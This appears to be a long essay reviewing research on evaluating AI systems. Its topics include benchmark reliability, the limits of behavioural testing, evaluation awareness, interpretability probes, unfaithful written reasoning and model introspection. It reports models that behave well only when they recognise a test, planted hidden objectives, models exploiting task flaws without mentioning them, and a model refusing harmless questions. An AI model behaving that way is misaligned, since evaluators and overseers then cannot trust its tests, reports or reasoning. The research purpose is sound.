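The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries and could get at least one answer right in every family, but their chance of giving 16 correct answers averaged only 85.8 percent. Small differences between models also grew on this stricter measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

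A model's score inevitably drops when it has to be right 16 times. If errors were random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would be right all 16 times only about 61 percent of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

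These figures probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. The figures also don't show that people are more reliable, since individual people got 90.8 percent of the original questions right and nobody had to answer the same question repeatedly.

The exam also shows that what a model can do may differ from what it tends to do. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 percent of the time, although the questions were harmless. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0 to 67.4 percent. A refusal helps a user who needs an answer no more than a mistake does, but it does not show that the model was unable to answer.

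Counting successes does not work the same way for hidden aims, because a model that suppresses an aim during testing can leave the same record as one that never had it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make this point in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents on AI, and argue that governments increasingly want evidence that hidden aims are absent and that behavioral tests cannot supply it. They accept such tests for more limited claims, such as that a model's bias stays within certain bounds.

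### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that behavior alone cannot show whether a system is intelligent. He imagined programmers who write every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth. It converses as well as its programmers could, but it only looks up lines they wrote. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, so whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

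One objection to Block's argument is that nobody could build his machine. If each line had only 1,000 sensible continuations, conversations of 30 lines would require 10^90 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block replied that the machine only had to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to a logical behaviorist who thinks that being intelligent just means being disposed to behave in certain ways. But testers study machines that exist. If a real system can converse sensibly about almost anything, the table it would need is too large to exist, so the conversation is good evidence that the system does something more general than looking up lines.

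Block's argument is more troubling for short tests. A table of answers to a few hundred questions would fit on any phone, and a model can acquire something like such a table if the questions appear in its training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even one copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private.

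Two models can give identical answers for different reasons, even when neither has memorized them. Barez and colleagues describe how one model may rely on features that remain reliable in new situations, while another relies on a shortcut that happens to work on the test. A behaviorist can fairly answer that this difference matters only if it eventually affects what the models do, but a company would like to know which kind of model it has before deploying it.

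As in Watson's color experiment, a tester can vary the suspected shortcut and see whether the model's answers change. The method works well when the tester has thought of the right alternative explanation. It is harder to apply when the alternative is that the system is responding to being tested.

### What a finite test leaves open

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this difficulty as a theorem. He treats a system as a rule that gives the probability of each action, given the interaction so far and any cues about whether it is a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

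- The tester observes the system only in a finite set of interactions.
- The possible systems include some whose behavior depends on cues that are correlated with testing.
- At least two possible systems with different aims behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently in some others.

The tests therefore cannot distinguish those two systems. The probability of any record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and of the system's responses. The tester follows the same procedure with both systems, and both give each response with the same probability, so they are equally likely to produce any given record. No method of judging the records can identify which system produced them more reliably than guessing.

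The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. One could prove something similar about rats, since any finite set of experiments is compatible with the theory that rats behave differently when nobody is studying them. Psychologists ignore that theory because they have no reason to believe it. The theorem is more worrying for AI because a system might well learn to respond to signs of a test, in which case more tests with the same signs would not reveal how it behaves without them. Tests can still find failures and show how a system behaves within the range they cover, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that they are useless or that verification is always impossible. The theorem also applies to systems that are not deceptive but rely on some feature of the test that is missing elsewhere.

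He also derives a limit on how differently a system can behave in tests and in ordinary use. The limit depends on how much its observations reveal about which of the two it is in:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference between testing and ordinary use in the probability of any action or set of actions, and I is the information that the observations carry about the setting, measured in natural units. If I is 0.005, V can be at most 0.1, so no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in ordinary use than under test. If the observations reveal the setting completely, I is about 0.69 and the formula gives a number above 1, which sets no limit. Testers therefore have good reason to make tests resemble ordinary use. But 10 percentage points is still a lot if the action is disastrous and the system never took it during testing.

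### How much a hundred passes should reassure a tester

A tester rarely needs to rule out every alternative. She can instead ask how much a good record should change her mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and a 90 percent chance that it behaves well everywhere and so passes every test. She then runs 100 tests, and the system passes them all.

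If a system of the bad kind always recognizes tests, it is also certain to pass them. Both kinds of system are then equally likely to produce this record, so the probability remains 10 percent, and it would remain so even after a thousand passes.

Each test might have an independent 2 percent chance of exposing a bad system, perhaps because the system sometimes mistakes a test for ordinary use. The chance that a bad system passes all 100 tests is then 0.98^100, or about 0.13. Multiplying the tester's odds of 1 to 9 that the system is bad by 0.13 gives about 1 to 68, so the probability falls to about 1.5 percent. After 200 passes it would be about 0.2 percent.

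It matters that the tests are independent. If all 100 share a format and a system that recognizes one will recognize them all, they provide little more evidence than a single test. If the whole set has a 2 percent chance of exposing the system, the probability falls only from 10 to 9.8 percent.

The tester will usually not know whether a bad system would always recognize her tests. Suppose she starts with a 10 percent probability that the system is bad, split equally between systems that always recognize tests, and so pass them, and systems that have a 2 percent chance of failing each one. After 100 passes, the probability that the system is bad is about 5.9 percent, and further passes cannot bring it below about 5.3 percent. At that point she would learn more from a different kind of test than from more of the same.

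### Measurements of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asking questions such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

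The score depends on the questions asked and on which model produced the transcript. Questions that work well for one model can do little better than chance with another, so Li and colleagues chose up to five for each model. When six models judged one another's transcripts of coding agents in real use, they mistook the transcripts for tests about half the time. All six rated the transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

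Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably brings out more of its ability to recognize tests than it would use unprompted, unless it answers dishonestly. Researchers also count how often models mention testing in their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of its runs in some tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts are a lower limit on how often models recognize tests, because a model may recognize one without writing that it does.

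Recognizing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they seemed to be under observation and when they did not. Only 5 showed a gap of more than 1 percent. The paper also cites a study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behavior.

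*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Some of the good behavior in such a test therefore depends on the model recognizing that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

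Part of the disagreement may come from using the term "evaluation awareness" for several different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 models whose parameters anyone can download, argues that safety claims based on test scores can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. *Xeno-Interpretability* similarly treats evaluation awareness as a group of partly related phenomena.

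None of these measurements gives the tester the chance that a test will expose a system that would misbehave elsewhere, which is the figure she needs. A model that scores 0.89 makes some mistakes in telling tests from real use, and 100 varied tests might well expose it. But if it behaves well whenever there is any doubt, it will mostly err by treating real use as a test, and it will hardly ever misbehave during a test. Such caution would also make it behave better in ordinary use, though perhaps not on the occasions that matter most.

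### Questionnaires and richer tests

Many safety tests describe a situation to a system and ask about it, rather than placing the system in that situation. One item that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young quote casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained, as the parents asked. A model that picks the second option has shown that it knows which answer is acceptable, but not that it would actually take proper care of anything.

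Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare such questions with the work of an agent. In a questionnaire, a model might read that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. An agent in that position would see a stream of messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and an email about the new version. It would have to work out the relevant facts without being asked the question, and it could do many things besides answer yes or no. Its actions would also change what it saw next, and the model would be processing very different material. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that answers to questionnaires are unlikely to represent what agents built on the same models will do, but concede that their evidence is preliminary.

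Psychologists have the same problem with people's self-reports. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it behave in more extraverted ways. Watson accepted a subject's spoken report of whether two lights matched because he could have trained the subject to give the same answer without words. By that standard, a model's statement about what it would do is very weak evidence unless testers have checked such statements against what agents do.

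The criticism of questionnaires is a reason to improve behavioral tests, not to abandon them. Cherep and colleagues want testers to study AI agents the way other scientists study behavior, by observing them in detail, changing their surroundings and working out what strategy they are following. In their example, two negotiators get the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Both would get the same score if it were based on the discount, but anyone who reads the conversations can see the difference.

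In one case from robotics, researchers restricted a controller so that it could only run each motor at full power or not at all. It did as well as ordinary controllers in standard simulated tests, but such abrupt commands can damage a real robot. In another case, a very simple controller that ignored its sensors did about as well as more complex ones that had learned to walk. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the complex controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. In both cases, the difference between the controllers was visible in their behavior once someone looked at the actions themselves or changed the conditions.

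Tests of this kind address much of the worry about shortcuts. They also help detect hidden aims, because varied and realistic tests are more likely to be independent of one another and harder to recognize. But a more elaborate test is still finite, and Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to it just as it does to a questionnaire.

### Evidence from inside the system

Psychologists in 1913 could not copy their subjects, rerun them from the same starting point or operate on them without lasting harm. Researchers who have a model's internal parameters can do the equivalent of all three. No reader in Nisbett and Bellows's study could rate the job application both with and without the spilled coffee, but a tester can give each version to a separate copy of the same model, as often as she likes. This alone is a great advantage for purely behavioral tests. She can also switch off part of the network,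 see what changes, and switch it on again, whereas Watson could not restore a rat's eyes after removing them.

Barez and colleagues survey mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations. A common tool is the probe, a simple program that learns to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary-use prompts in the six models it examines, with scores above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues used. A probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the behavior changes.

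Evidence from inside AI models has revealed things that tests of behavior missed. Researchers trained a model to behave well in tests and badly otherwise, and standard safety training did not remove the bad behavior. Barez and colleagues report that a later probe could predict when the model was about to misbehave, with a score above 0.99. Seth and Sankarapu cite other probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. They also describe a blind game in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the model's internals and training data.

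In all these cases, however, the researchers had planted the bad behavior or could tell which answers were deceptive, so they could train the probe on examples or check what it found. Nobody can be sure that an aim that arose by itself would look the same inside the network. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment," but says that "failure to do so tells us little." Behavioral tests have much the same weakness, since they too are better at finding a problem than at ruling one out.

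Altering a network can also mislead, as operations on rats did. Switching off part of a network may disturb more than researchers intended, or have no visible effect because another part performs the same function.

Interpretability researchers have become more modest about what they expect to explain. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's team described turning from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic had made a similar change, from trying to fully understand how networks work to research that might help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Barez and colleagues consider the idea that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer largely untested, and complain that researchers often accept explanations because they seem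 plausible. Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to use internal evidence, but do not think it is mature enough to fill the gap left by behavioral tests by itself. They add that independent testers usually lack the access they would need.

Lindsey nevertheless thinks that the need for internal evidence is growing. Testers have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

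Even an imperfect probe could help the tester whose system always recognizes tests. Suppose the probe never gives a false alarm and detects half of all systems that behave well only when tested. If it finds nothing, the probability that her system is one of them falls from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent, whereas 100 passed tests had left it at 10 percent. She would have difficulty justifying the assumed detection rate, because researchers can measure a probe's success only on bad systems they already know about.

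## What an AI system's reports about itself are worth

A language model learns to write by predicting text that people wrote, including a great deal about their thoughts, images and moods. It can therefore produce a fluent description of an inner life without observing anything. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model wrote six lines and listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. According to this account, it had jotted down phrases, pictured a herd on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times". The model cannot read anything aloud, but its account is a fair description of how a person might write a poem.

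Watson's objection to introspective data applies more strongly to an AI system's reports about itself than to those of Titchener's observers. Critics could only suspect that practice at Cornell had taught the observers what to say, whereas training a language model largely consists of teaching it what people say. Companies then train the model further in how to describe itself. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their reports are accurate, because the models learned from much the same text, much as Titchener's students had all learned from him.

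But some of a model's self-reports would pass Watson's test for the man matching lights, because a researcher can verify them without relying on the model's word. If a model reports that it doesn't know the capital of a country, a researcher can check by asking for the capital. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for the features of the options, and the models could then state the weights accurately. Unlike Morris and colleagues in their study of rental homes, these researchers had set the weights themselves, so the models could not have copied them from human text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may still have been recalling something they learned in training instead of observing how they were choosing.

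### Two definitions of AI introspection

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. A model's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants fails this test, because imitation of human writers explains the account better than a causal link does. They thought a model's report of its own sampling temperature could meet the test.

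Before each word, a model computes a score for every word it might write next, and a program then picks one at random, favoring the higher scores. The temperature, T, controls how strongly it favors them. The chance of picking word i is proportional to

exp(zᵢ / T)

where zᵢ is the word's score. If one word scores a point more than another, it is 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5 but only 1.9 times as likely at 1.5, so a high temperature produces more surprising text. The operator chooses the temperature when running the model, so the model cannot have learned the current value in training.

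When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none, and it sometimes answered about body temperature. Its answers improved when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants first and judge from that. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered that its temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered that its temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan called this a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had affected the answer through the sentence.

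Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected that anyone could judge the temperature from the sentence. They imagined an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he correctly reports that he has a fever, his report has the right causal history, but nobody would call it introspection. They proposed that an AI system introspects only if it has privileged access, meaning that it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider without special knowledge of the situation could with the same amount of computation or less.

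They also tested four models from OpenAI and Google. They asked each for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. In a second test, models judged whether sentences that they or other models had written were produced at a low or high temperature. The models did no better than chance, and were no more accurate about their own temperature than a different model reading the same sentence.

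Comșa and Shanahan offered their examples to clarify a concept and did not measure accuracy. But their definition requires an accurate report, so these four models mostly fail it too. Privileged access is the more useful standard for anyone deciding whether to ask a model about itself, because if an outsider can do as well from the same text, the model's answer adds nothing. Nisbett and Wilson held people to the same standard. Oddly, under this standard a report could stop counting as introspective when somebody invents an easier way to measure the same state.

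Some models may be able to report things about themselves that are harder to learn from their behavior. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, and these models were more accurate than other models trained to predict the same responses from records of the first models' behavior. Comșa and Shanahan point out that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

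### How a concept-injection experiment works

In the temperature studies, a model had only its own text to go on. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report states that had not yet shown up in anything they wrote. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and a researcher can change its activity in any of them. The main experiment goes like this:

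1. The researcher asks the model to tell him about bread and records its activity just before it answers. He subtracts the average activity for 100 other words, and what remains serves as the pattern for bread.
2. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials.
3. On an injection trial he adds the pattern for bread to the activity in one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On a control trial he adds nothing.
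4. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. A second model scores the answer. To succeed, the first model must answer coherently, report an injected thought and name the right concept, and it must not name the concept before reporting the thought.

The order matters because the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" even if it has detected nothing. Writing "I am thinking about bread" therefore does not show that the model detected anything.

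Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of injection trials at the best layer and strength. The released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials. To check whether injection simply makes a model say yes, Lindsey asked 20 questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection did not produce more yeses. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore told it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected injections in 18 percent of 50 trials. Random patterns had to be about four times as strong as concept injections, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

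The result depended on telling the model what to expect. When Lindsey injected concepts and asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey had the model read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect. So the model seems to have consulted its earlier activity to decide what it had intended, which is some evidence of introspection. The made-up reasons are less encouraging, because they resemble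 the reasons people gave for choosing a photograph they had in fact rejected.

### Detecting a change and naming it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with downloadable parameters, Qwen and Llama. Both often detected an injection but could not identify the concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three quarters of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it.

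Two other results support the same conclusion. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting before the model began to answer, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but at the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also came later in the answer, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, while wrong ones came after about 12. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess. If the injection continues long enough, it pushes the guess toward the right word.

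Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a similar division inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some components respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other components that would produce the default answer, "no". Largely different components, in later layers, produce the name of the concept.

Two studies suggest that a model's reports sometimes carry information about the content of its internal states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. The model detected 0.3 percent of injections, but 39.9 percent when they included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, the model's responses carried 1.05 bits of information about which one had been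 injected, out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes its name more probable whether or not the model recognizes it.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested for this directly with models that accept images as well as text. They showed Gemma 3 27B a plain gray picture and injected a concept. When they asked about injected thoughts, it gave the exact word for the concept in 31.3 percent of trials. When they asked instead for the first word that came to mind, it gave that word in only 3.3 percent, so the injection alone does not explain the correct answers. Four other models showed no such advantage, and a fifth could not follow the instructions for the comparison.

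Gemma's success was also fragile. With an unrelated object in the picture, it detected only 15.3 percent of injections and fully succeeded in 2.7 percent. At twice the injection strength, in 51 percent of trials it reported the injected concept as something it could see. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it still reported an injected thought for 93 percent of pictures of objects, giving "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

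The table gives the main results in percent. Lederman and Mahowald's figures are for the best layer on each measure and count only coherent answers.

| Study | Model | Detected the injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20 | about 20 | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 of 50 |
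| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 44.7 | 34.7 | 3 of 972 |

### Whether injection is the check that early laboratories lacked

Concept injection lets a researcher manipulate an internal state and test reports about it, much as Wood manipulated the apparatus at Nancy to test what the observers reported. Nobody at Cornell or Würzburg could place a faint image in an observer's mind, or leave it out, and then see whether the report changed. Lindsey could do the equivalent and also count false alarms, which provides an independent check on reports of injected concepts.

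It is less clear what a model has reported correctly when it passes. Singh and colleagues pointed out that in Lindsey's experiment a model's state was unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a model could succeed by responding to anything odd. They added trials in which they left the model's activity unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injections on these trials too. When the models had to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama did about as well as chance and favored "injection", while Qwen favored "neither". Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude model that Lindsey had used.

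Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activity can be a form of introspection. They altered a model's activity at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model which it was. When there was a change, three small models located it correctly about 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the positions. However, Zou and colleagues had kept only the concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, and one model wrongly reported a change in more than a third of the unaltered texts.

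Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition of introspection, which requires a model to represent its own states as such. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would detect injections without meeting this requirement. But their result matters even under the looser definition, because a model that reports an injected thought when someone has only changed the prompt has made a false report about itself.

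Other experiments compare a model's report with what a researcher can measure. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activity of eight fairly small models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, their answers were no better than guessing (0.5007, where chance is 0.5). Yet the activity contained the information, since probes could detect the changes from it with an accuracy of 95.8 percent in one model and 75 percent in another. One model always gave the same answer but was less confident after a real change. A model trained to report such changes, however, got all 200 of its test trials right.

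In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied a model that does report changes to its activity. They altered its activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. After training, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time and the probe 99.1 percent. Probes also beat chance in untrained networks with random parameters. The model may therefore need only to pick up an obvious trace of the change to score well.

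By Song and colleagues' definition, this success does not show privileged access if a probe that takes little computation does better. But the probe had learned from several hundred labeled examples, which might count as special knowledge of the situation. The need for such examples is also the best argument for asking models at all, because a researcher has to know what to train a probe to find, whereas a model's report might include something nobody had thought to look for.

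A model's reports of injections are also less reliable outside the laboratory, where injections are rare. Suppose a model detects 44.7 percent of injections, as Gemma did when shown a gray picture, and gives a false alarm in 0.3 percent of cases without one. In an experiment where half the trials contain an injection, nearly every report of one is correct. If only one conversation in a thousand contains an injection, about seven reports in eight will be false alarms. Denials are not very informative even in the experiment, because about 36 percent of them occur in trials with an injection.

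The check also covers only the states that researchers know how to inject. An observer at Cornell who matched colors well had not shown that he could describe a thought. Similarly, a model that can report an injected concept may be unable to report why it refused a request. Lindsey acknowledges that injection creates a situation that does not occur in training, and that an injected pattern may represent more than the word researchers attach to it. Injection has shown that some models' reports can depend on their internal states in the right way, which is a reason to test other kinds of report, each against its own check, before relying on them.

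### Written reasoning as thinking aloud

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This resembles the thinking aloud that Watson recommended, and in one respect it is better evidence. The model's earlier steps become input to its later ones, so they can help produce the answer, whereas a person's remarks may only accompany the thinking. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

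Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation reports what influenced its answer by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and this and similar biases lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and all but one cited other reasons without mentioning the bias.

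Models trained specifically to reason do better, but they still often fail to mention what influenced their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer in their questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let the models score highly without solving the problem. The models exploited the flaw on more than 99 percent of the questions, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

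Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such rationalization was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned in writing first.

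Two studies in the same year reported very different figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so there is no single rate of faithfulness. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. But Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a task is hard enough for a model to need written steps, the model has trouble hiding what it is doing from someone who reads them. Ferrara also cites work on DeepSeek R1 in which the reasoning included politically sensitive information that the final answer left out.

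Explanations that a model gives afterwards are less reliable. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. But inside the network, one set of components had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

All these models are old by the standards of 2026, and their rates may not hold for current ones. As models get better at reasoning without writing, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning, and what they do write will be a less complete record of it.

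### Reports about feelings

All the reports discussed so far are about computation, and a researcher can in principle check whether they are true. There is no agreed way to check a model's report that it is sad. One of the 50 words in Lindsey's main experiment was "sadness". A model that detects and names this injected concept has correctly reported which pattern the researcher added, but it would get the same score whether or not it felt anything. In some other trials, Claude claimed to have emotional responses to the injected concept, and Lindsey warns that the experiment cannot show whether those claims had any basis.

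Lederman and Mahowald's controls give a reason for caution. At one setting, Qwen under injection reported in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected real injections at a higher rate at the same setting, but these results show that disturbing a model's activity can produce claims about experience that nobody would accept.

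Companies also influence whether a model denies having feelings, so a denial is not necessarily safer to believe. Macar and colleagues removed the part of Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests, because they suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. At the strength they used, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Some of its earlier denials had therefore been wrong about something researchers could check. A single document had a similar effect on Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model. If training and wording change answers this much where there is a right answer, they could also determine whether a model claims or denies having feelings.

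Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed in 2023 to train models to answer checkable questions about themselves accurately, in the hope that the ability would extend to questions about consciousness and preferences. Comșa and Shanahan object that it might be impossible to identify what connects the resulting reports to the model's internal states. The training would give some reason to take such reports more seriously, but it might improve only the answers that researchers can check, and they would have no way to tell whether the others had become more accurate.

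People's reports of pain have support that a model's lack. A person with a toothache has a nervous system like the listener's and often a visibly bad tooth, and as Skinner described, he learned the word from parents who could see such signs when he was in pain. A language model learned the word from text about other people's pain, so its correct use of the word is no evidence that it has ever been in pain, though it does not prove the opposite. Theories of consciousness do not settle the matter, because on some, a model that represents its own states would meet an important condition for being conscious, while others make consciousness depend on biology and treat that ability as irrelevant. Lindsey's results bear at most on whether information in a model is available for reasoning and report, and Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about AI consciousness from them.
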